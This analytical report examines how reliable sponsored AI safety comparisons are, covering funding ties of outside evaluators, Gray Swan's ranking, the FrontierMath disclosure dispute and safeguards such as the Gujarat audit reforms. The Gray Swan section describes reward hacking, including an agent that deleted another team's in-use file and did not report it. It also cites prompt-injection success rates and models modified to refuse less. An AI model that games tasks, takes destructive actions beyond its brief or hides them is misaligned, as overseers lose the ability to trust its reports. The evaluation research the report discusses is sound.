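Selection also exaggerates the margin. If both products let through 5% of attacks and each comparison makes 400 attempts on each product, the best of five results will favour the sponsor by about 1.8 percentage points on average, through chance alone. The sponsor might publish rates of 4.1% and 5.9%, and a buyer would conclude that the rival was over 40% easier to attack.

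A win selected from several comparisons provides very little evidence that the sponsor's product is safer, even when it is. Suppose a safer product would win 80% of comparisons and an equally safe one would win 50%. A win in a single planned comparison is then 1.6 times as likely if the product is safer. But if the sponsor runs five comparisons, it is almost certain to have at least one win to report either way (99.97% if the product is safer and 96.9% if it is equally safe).

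Selective publication appears to be the main cause of the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered in advance between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the sample. In a back-of-the-envelope exercise, Oostrom estimates that including the missing trials would remove between half and nearly all of the effect if they resembled the unpublished trials that Oostrom did find. The effect shrank after medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005, though other publishing norms were changing too.

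Oostrom estimated that measured differences in trial design, such as dose, length and patients' ages, explained only about 4% of the effect, though the true share could plausibly be as high as 45%. The estimate covers only the features that trial reports record. It seems to conflict with Heres and colleagues' list of design choices, but they admitted they couldn't prove that any of those choices had changed a result.

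Selective publication could be a bigger problem in AI than in drug research. A late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, which limits how many a company can run and hide. A few hundred automated attacks on a coding agent cost far less, and a company can repeat them whenever it releases a new version.

### What is known about AI tests

No study appears to have systematically compared sponsored and unsponsored results on AI safety. Most of the evidence that comes close measures something else.

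Sarah Johnson of Endor Labs, a software security company, writes in *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark* (2026) that whoever publishes a security benchmark wins it "almost every time". She reads many benchmarks but gives no count to support the claim. She says that her job is to get people to buy Endor Labs' products and that the company won its own recent test. She has some interest in casting doubt on competitors' results, though she applies the same criticism to her own company's.

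The rule also has exceptions. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each published some results that favoured the other.

Johnson suggests a cause that the drug studies don't cover. Many benchmarks begin as tools that a company's engineers use to measure their own progress. The product then improves on exactly what the benchmark measures, and wins without anyone manipulating the comparison. If that is the cause, the product's lead should shrink on held-out scenarios.

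*SemVerBench* (2026) provides a little evidence against one kind of favouritism. It tests whether AI models understand the rules for software version numbers, using many questions written by models from several companies. No model did significantly better on questions by its own company's models. Google's Gemini did worse, scoring 70.0% on its own family's questions and 83.9% on those by other companies' models. But the correct answers came from running existing software, so a judge couldn't favour any model, and no sponsor was paying for a favourable result.

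Other researchers have studied industry money in AI without measuring which way it shifts results. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) warns that funding could skew findings about language models, but its evidence comes from studies of drugs and nutrition. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI coding tools, calls GitHub's studies of its own assistant rigorous but tells readers to take vendor funding into account when weighing findings, without specifying how much.

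The drug figure is a poor substitute for one on AI comparisons, because the effect of sponsorship varies between fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses 206 papers on milk, juice and soft drinks. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher with full industry funding than with none. None of the 16 experiments funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

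Sponsors of AI tests may have more freedom to shape the findings than drug companies. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight reran the rival models under one set-up, and 22 copied at least some rival scores from elsewhere. Only eight included any third-party evaluation.

Measuring the effect in AI would also be hard because scores differ even when no sponsor is involved. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For Llama 3.2, one outside organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model. But someone who saw only one of these scores and who funded it could easily have attributed the score to the funding.

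The same collection shows how little material there is for a direct check. Only 12 of the 401 models had scores from both their own developer and an outsider, and MMLU-Pro doesn't measure safety. A study would need about 80 sponsored and 80 unsponsored safety comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Flacco and colleagues found, at the usual 5% threshold. Oostrom's method would be even harder to follow because it requires comparisons of the same pairs of products, and AI companies often replace a product within months.

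## How independent are the organisations that test AI systems?

None of the main outside testers is fully independent of the companies whose models it tests. Some accept no money from AI companies, but they usually still need a company's permission to examine a model before its release. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside testers, but that questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

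*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent testers as those that can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, model access and funding. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests and to keep doing so over time, which rules out a tester that could lose its access next month.

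### How an outside test works

An outside organisation can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites it. Apollo Research (2026), which also tested the auto mode classifier, notes that several developers have voluntarily given some outside testers early access to their models. Because this access is voluntary, a developer can leave a critical tester out of the next round. After release, anyone can buy ordinary access, though the terms of service may forbid attacks on the model.

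Testers could soften a report in the hope of being invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside testers, can't stop companies from using future access to pressure them. It gives the invented example of a tester who fears that anything less than a glowing report will end the relationship. The example explains how the pressure would work but isn't evidence of how often testers give in to it.

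Testers also get different levels of access. Some can only send prompts and read the replies, as a customer would. Others receive internal documents, a version of the model without its safeguards, or the model's private reasoning. A few can also examine the model's inner workings. Deeper access produces better evidence but exposes more trade secrets, which gives the developer a stronger reason to check the report before publication.

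A tester that can only send prompts has to trust that the developer has supplied the same model customers will get. Qihoo, for example, gave antivirus testers a product configured differently from the one it gave customers. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have developed a partial check for such substitutions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score. The same method can detect when a company has changed the model behind an interface, so a tester could cheaply repeat the check after release.

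Testers have agreed to different terms for company review of their reports. METR, a Californian non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and what risks they pose, said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. It added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. A company with that power can block a finding without asking the tester to change it.

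Redaction is a milder form of control. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential. But the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed, though METR did tell them that evidence was missing. When a tester publishes no report of its own, as seems to be the case with Trajectory Labs, readers have only the developer's account.

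The number of outside testers a company uses is a poor guide to how independent they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a diverse range of outside testers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has good reason to reward this, since several testers are more likely than one to find a given flaw. But a company could invite ten testers and require them all to get its approval before publishing.

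### Who funds the testers

METR and Transluce are non-profit research organisations. Gray Swan and Irregular are security companies whose customers include AI developers. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Apollo Research began as a grant-funded research group.

| Tester | Where its money comes from | What it needs from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, with none from employees of leading AI companies | Model access and free usage |
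| Transluce | Donations, including some from employees of AI companies | Model access |
| Apollo Research | Charitable grants when it started in 2023 | Early access to models |
| Gray Swan | Investors and more than 20 customers | Sales and access |
| Irregular | Investors and work for AI developers | Sales and access |
| AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Early access to models |

METR has the strictest rules on money. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR had not accepted payment from the leading AI labs for running evaluations. METR also turns down donations made by those companies' employees or at their direction. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain. It does accept free model access and tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for)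 from developers.

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations. Staff can't test a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it.

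Transluce also discloses, alongside its results, any funding from the tested company's immediate competitors or their employees. This is especially useful for comparisons. If Transluce ranked Claude above GPT, a reader who saw only that OpenAI employees had given 6% might think any bias would favour OpenAI. The 32% from Anthropic employees suggests that any bias would more likely favour Anthropic. METR's ban avoids this conflict but gives up the funding, whereas Transluce accepts it and lets readers judge whether it affected the results.

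The two commercial firms face a more direct conflict, because a lab that dislikes its results can hire someone else. Irregular, known until 2025 as Pattern Labs, raised $80 million that year and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It both tests developers' models and helps defend them. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well its contracts protect unwelcome findings or how much of its revenue comes from each lab.

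Apollo's public arguments for credible testing focus on access and method. It wants evaluations that are "rigorous and hard to game", which would improve the evidence no matter who paid for it. But Apollo also works with companies it tests. In 2025, for example, it published research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Such projects give a tester rare knowledge of how a model works, but also a working relationship it may not want to damage.

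The AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on the labs for income. But its parent department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services. In February 2025 the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day that it gave the institute its present name. The institute describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. This is a modest claim, and less useful to a government that wants to promote a company than a certificate of safety would be.

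Staff and donors connect many of the testers to the industry and to each other. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. One of METR's board members had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another organisation in the forum, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman traced much of the funding to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

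These ties don't show which way a tester would be biased. A former employee may be loyal to an old company or unusually critical of it, and donors who fear AI catastrophe presumably want testers to find dangers. But if two testers share advisers and funders, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two that have nothing in common.

### Who controls the computers

Free access makes testers dependent on the companies that provide it, and a list of donations won't show this. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as the tester's own resource, because the donor can't usually withdraw it during the funded period. They treat credits from a technology company as only partly under the tester's control, because the company can cancel them. Under this scheme, METR's donated money would count as its own, but its free tokens would not.

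The team applied its scheme to twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers often supplied data, language knowledge and task ideas, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computers and the evaluation rules. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. The sample is small, and the team could include only projects with enough public documentation.

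They found a similar division in three joint tests by government AI institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model. Its staff received credit as co-authors, but the institute might not have been able to check the results if it had doubted them.

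Contributors to a commercial comparison are real partners only if they can verify the score. A rival's engineers may help write the attack scenarios, but they can't verify the score if the sponsor runs every attack on its own computers.

### Gray Swan's ranking of its customers

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of AI models on 17 benchmarks, on 1 December 2026. The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an agent games a task's scoring or takes a forbidden shortcut. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

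According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Of the 20 models, the seven with the lowest scores all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This table shows a selection:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
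|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The leading models' scores probably reflect very few incidents. If a model cheats once in five runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, it scores 0.8% (20% ÷ 25), which is Astra's result. Sol's 1.1% doesn't fit five runs per scenario, so some scenarios must have had more runs. Even so, a few extra incidents would change the order of the leading models.

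Gray Swan's confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If Gemini 4 Neon's score is about as uncertain, the two models would need to be nearly five percentage points apart to rule out chance at the usual threshold, but they are 3.9 points apart. The data are therefore not enough to show that every model in the top seven cheats less than the best Gemini, though they do show that Astra cheats far less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios.

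Gray Swan does business with both companies at the top. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. In the same announcement, Link says that 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan's work and that developers use its benchmarks in their safety checks before release.

Gray Swan has another tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that he led the four-person panel that can halt OpenAI's releases on safety grounds. Faisal's article quotes Kolter on the ranking but identifies him only as a co-founder of Gray Swan. Under a rule like Transluce's, someone in his role would probably have to stay out of any test of OpenAI's models.

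None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured its customers, and the other results don't consistently match its business ties. Meta is a customer too, but none of its models is in the top seven. Nvidia is helping Gray Swan to build 12 more benchmarks, yet on the indirect prompt injection test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test.

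Gray Swan's customers could also score well for reasons other than favouritism. Companies that care about reward hacking may be more likely to pay for outside tests, and those that have used Gray Swan's private tests may have fixed the flaws they exposed. A better score is deserved if the company's model now cheats less everywhere, but it overstates the improvement if the model has only learned to handle Gray Swan's style of scenario. A test of the same behaviour by a firm with different customers would help distinguish these explanations.

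Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy, and acknowledges selling private evaluations to developers. The tracker links to its independence policy and a way to report errors, and anyone can download results for each model and environment. Like CAISI, Gray Swan keeps the test questions private.

Readers could better judge the ranking if Gray Swan also published how much each ranked company pays it. The firm has a further conflict, similar to Cisco's, because it sells Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour by models and agents. On 2 December it added a prompt-injection result for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", apparently a version of Nvidia's model with Gray Swan's own protection. For that entry, Gray Swan tested a product it also sells.

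### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows that undisclosed funding can damage trust in a tester even if its scores are right. Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard original problems, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had supported it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had reached 2%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

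Many people learned of the arrangement only in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had contributed problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. A developer could use such access to train a model on the answers or to learn which kinds of problem to train it for.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

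Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. For 50 of these, OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much worse on those 50 than on the others, that would suggest it had benefited from the solutions. This comparison can detect only a large effect, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

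In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December and used less computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But after the late disclosure, some readers were bound to suspect cheating, and Epoch had no earlier test of its own to cite in response.

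Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but Epoch AI still lost credibility because readers had relied on its apparent independence when they judged o3's score. Its *Funders* page now lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates, including $22.7 million from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A list of donors might not include a company that commissions a benchmark, so a tester needs to disclose such contracts separately, ideally to contributors before they begin work and to the public when it publishes the benchmark.

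### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside testers also depend on people inside the companies to explain the systems and point out where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

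The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

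The two accounts could both be partly true. A message to METR could contain information that OpenAI's policies restricted, and its sender could sincerely believe that the job required sending it. The public doesn't have the messages, the policies or the investigation's findings, so it can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished staff for being candid.

OpenAI's remaining staff may now be more cautious with outside testers. METR can still ask formal questions, but an employee who fears dismissal is less likely to mention a problem nobody has asked about. This could distort comparisons between companies, because a developer whose staff speak freely will give testers more flaws to report and may look less safe than one whose staff stay silent.

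### Do companies act on what testers find?

Companies have rarely announced a specific fix in response to an outside finding. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models.

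The researchers narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but took binding action in only one case.

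The 86% figure may overstate how often companies ignored serious warnings, because a company counted as responding only if it described a particular change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and publicly credited the outside finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings with no recorded response, for example, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Outsiders cannot check whether the real number is closer to 102 or to the 25 responses on record.

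Silent fixes also mislead people who use published comparisons. A buyer may reject a product for a flaw its maker has already fixed, or choose one that still has the flaw. Unless the company announces the fix or someone repeats the test, the buyer can't tell which ranking is out of date.

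## Which safeguards would make sponsored comparisons more reliable?

The best-supported safeguard is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own testers. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this on pollution auditors, combined with surprise rechecks of their work. The auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the legal limits. The evidence for other safeguards is mostly indirect, and one of them, disclosing conflicts of interest, made advisers more biased in some experiments.

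### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater. Each plant originally hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over a false report.

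*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

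The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The old system continued at 240 of them, while the other 233 got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
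- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, where about 56% of their readings were within the legal limit. The auditors had reported about 85%. The new system narrowed that 29-point gap by 23 points. Plants under the new system also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to see more honest figures. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28% and attributes it mainly to the dirtiest plants.

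Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms. But some of the Gujarat auditors were apparently making up numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same changes would work on a tester who favours a client without realising it.

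Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business despite the rechecks. And neither change would help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

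Checking more often may not be enough either. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a parallel experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four per plant a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

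Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed price. Companies can therefore pay for testing without choosing who does it.

### Which parts could carry over to AI

A fixed fee is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A sponsor can pay the tester in full before the test begins, so the payment can't depend on the result. The tester may still hope to be hired again, which is why assigning testers to sponsors at random matters too.

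Random assignment requires a pool of qualified testers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and several have ties to each other or to AI companies. Random assignment also requires someone with the authority to assign testers. Gujarat's regulator had that authority over plants, but nobody has similar power over a company that wants to publish a comparison. A sponsor could still voluntarily ask a neutral body to draw a name from a published list.

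Rechecks are practical for automated attacks. Suppose a tester has recorded the wrong result for five of 72 scenarios, and a second team repeats 14 of them (about 20%), chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five errors is:

1 − (58/72 × 57/71 × 56/70 × 55/69 × 54/68) ≈ 67%

A tester who knew this would have good reason to be careful, even though no one would recheck most of the scenarios.

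But a recheck would catch fewer kinds of bias in AI comparisons than it did in Gujarat, where the regulator had already decided which pollutants to measure. An AI tester usually chooses the attacks, the rival's settings and the scoring. If the rival is badly configured, a second team that repeats the test exactly will get the same misleading result, so someone other than the sponsor also needs to review the test's design.

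### Disclosure of funding

Disclosure takes little effort, and readers need it to judge a sponsor's choices. However, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) concluded in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people don't discount biased advice enough when they know about the conflict of interest, and that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing it.

Cain's doctoral dissertation reports an experiment of this kind with 147 students. Some guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accuracy. Others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and suggest a value. The advisers earned more either when the guess was accurate or when it was too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

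| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own estimate | Average error in the final guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. The students who received the advice trusted it less, but not enough to offset the increase. The advice rose by $4.00, while the gap between the advice and the students' guesses grew by only about $2.50.

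One weakness is that students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the right answer. Cain and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with house prices, in which people had much better information. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that the people making the estimates again earned less when they knew about the conflict. The paper suggests that advisers exaggerate more when a conflict is disclosed either because they expect their audience to discount the advice and want to compensate, or because they feel that a warning makes biased advice fair.

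A misleading number can also influence people who have been warned about it. Cain's dissertation describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Telling them the figure came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. A buyer who reads "0% against 5.83%" may likewise remember the numbers but forget who paid for the comparison.

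Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments. They doubt those results because disclosure worked best where the experiment made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying.

Rivals can read and attack a published AI comparison, unlike private advice, and that should discourage the wildest exaggeration. Disclosing a conflict can also pressure people to follow bad advice, which could matter in a sales meeting but probably not to someone reading a report alone. In one experiment, 52% of people followed bad advice from an adviser with a hidden conflict, but 81% did so after the adviser disclosed it, partly because refusing felt like an accusation. The effect was much weaker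 when an outsider disclosed the conflict privately.

Loewenstein and colleagues found that disclosure helped when people received biased and unbiased advice together, each clearly labelled, and the bias was obvious. A sponsor could apply this by publishing the best unsponsored result beside its own. For the Codex test, that might have been the Gray Swan benchmark, which also favoured Claude.

*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) is an example of thorough disclosure. It compares ordinary AI models on cybersecurity tasks with "abliterated" versions that other people had modified to refuse less. Zabihi and Pelaseyed name the company that gave them computing credits and another that gave credits for tests run by outside providers, and they say their own firm, Superagent Technologies, paid the remaining costs. They also disclose that they are its chief executive and chief technology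 officer, name some of its backers, and say they have no other ties to the makers of the tested models.

The most useful line in the statement may be that the provider-sponsored results "are not independent replications", because many readers would have assumed that they were. The statement could also have given the value of the credits and explained how Superagent's business might gain from the findings.

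### Protections within a test

A sponsor that chooses its own tester can still limit how much either of them can influence the result. Most of the evidence for such safeguards comes from other fields or from cases where the safeguards were missing.

| Safeguard | Bias it reduces | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan published before testing | Choosing the scoring or the headline after seeing the results | Less freedom to pursue surprises | The sponsorship effect in drug trials shrank after journals required registration, though other norms changed too |
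| Rivals set up their own products and can reply | Mock rivals and poor settings | Delay, and time to prepare a special version | Linux's web score rose 84% between Mindcraft's first test and the rematch, partly because of better tuning |
| Held-out attacks | Tuning a product to the test | The tester needs new attacks for each round | Database vendors built features that suited a published test |
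| Adaptive attacks, with equal effort against each product | A fixed list that happens to suit the sponsor | Skilled labour, and results that vary with the attacker | One researcher's attack beat Claude Code in 60% to 80% of attempts after a fixed list had scored 0% |
| Release of all results | Publishing only the wins | The sponsor has to reveal its own failures | Unpublished trials may explain half or more of the sponsorship effect in antidepressant research |
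| Replication by a tester the sponsor didn't choose | Errors that favour the client | Someone has to pay for part of the test twice | The Gujarat experiment, as part of a package |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers record a plan before they start, covering the question, the product version and the methods. Testers could still change the plan if they explained why, and explore unexpected results if they reported them separately.

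Zabihi and Pelaseyed's paper shows why this separation matters. They named four main comparisons and labelled the rest exploratory. In one of the four, the abliterated version of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai solved 36 of 120 tasks, compared with 22 for the ordinary version. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur about 0.9% of the time. But four comparisons give four chances of a fluke, so they multiplied this by four to get 3.7%, just under the usual 5% threshold. If one task had gone differently, the figure would have been 5.9%. A reader who saw only the best comparison and didn't know about the other three would have been far too confident.

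A sponsor can publish its test plan and still keep the test cases secret. Before testing, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains the attacks. The hash is a short code that anyone with the file can recompute, and it changes if even one word of the file changes. An auditor who later receives the file can confirm that the sponsor didn't drop the scenarios its product failed.

A rival that sets up its own product for the test may supply a better version than customers get, which is known in antivirus testing as the "golden sample" problem. The tester can reduce this risk by repeating some of the attacks on a copy bought as an ordinary customer. Both companies also need the same cut-off date for updates. If either company releases a relevant fix before publication, as OpenAI did for Codex, the tester can rerun the affected part.

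The sponsor and the rival should also have an equal right to reply. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a company can either dispute findings with reasons or fix a problem and have the tester check again. A separate panel would examine technical disputes, and unresolved ones would stay visible in the record. In a comparison, this is fair only if the sponsor and the rival see the draft at the same time.

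A set of held-out attacks is most trustworthy the first time a tester uses it, because prompts sent to a hosted AI product pass through the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to find them. For adaptive attacks, the plan can give attackers the same number of hours and attempts against each product and hide the products' names where possible.

Releasing all results means releasing those of every comparison the sponsor ran. A sponsor that ran five comparisons and published only one would mislead readers, even if it published the full table for that one. It could avoid this by registering each comparison when it commissions it, so that any it later abandons are also on record. Within a single test, such as the one of Claude Code and Codex, publishing each product's failures per scenario would take almost no extra work.

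A useful replication repeats the original set-up first and then changes one thing at a time, so that a different result can be traced to its cause. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also obtained outside providers' results on the same 120 tasks, in which the ordinary version beat the abliterated version by 69 tasks to 56. The providers had used different test harnesses, server set-ups and grading software, and possibly different copies of the models, so nobody can tell which difference reversed the ranking. For hosted products, replication also requires the developer to keep the tested version available for a few months.

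### The risk of publishing working attacks

Outsiders can best check a comparison if they have the attacks used in it, but criminals could use those attacks too. A sponsor also has a commercial reason to exaggerate this risk, because secrecy hides weak test design. The danger depends on the attack. A trick that worked on one old model is probably safe to publish, but one that still makes a current product leak passwords is not.

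Zabihi and Pelaseyed published the outcome of each task, the exact model versions and their statistical code, but kept the full records of the agents' actions private. Anyone can use the published material to check the arithmetic, but not to check whether a recorded success was genuine. Researchers can apply for temporary, read-only access to extracts from the private records, subject to a security review.

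Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the tested company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the tester examined, the overall result and its limits. They also point to "data vaults", controlled environments that restrict copying, as a way to protect the confidential information that developers share with evaluators.

The sponsor of a comparison may receive the attacks that beat its own product, and fix the flaws, before the rival has seen any. To prevent this, the tester should send each company the successful attacks on its product on the same day, agree on a deadline for fixes, and publish retired examples afterwards. Until those examples are published, an outside expert can read a random sample of the attacks and report whether they were realistic and evenly matched.

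### What the standards and proposals for testers require

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for outside testers, bars people from a test if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the tested company. This is probably the rule that Kalkar and colleagues take from Conrad Stosz of Transluce and his co-authors. In a comparison, it should cover shares in any of the companies involved. The rule doesn't address a testing firm's income from its clients, which may be a larger conflict than one employee's shares.

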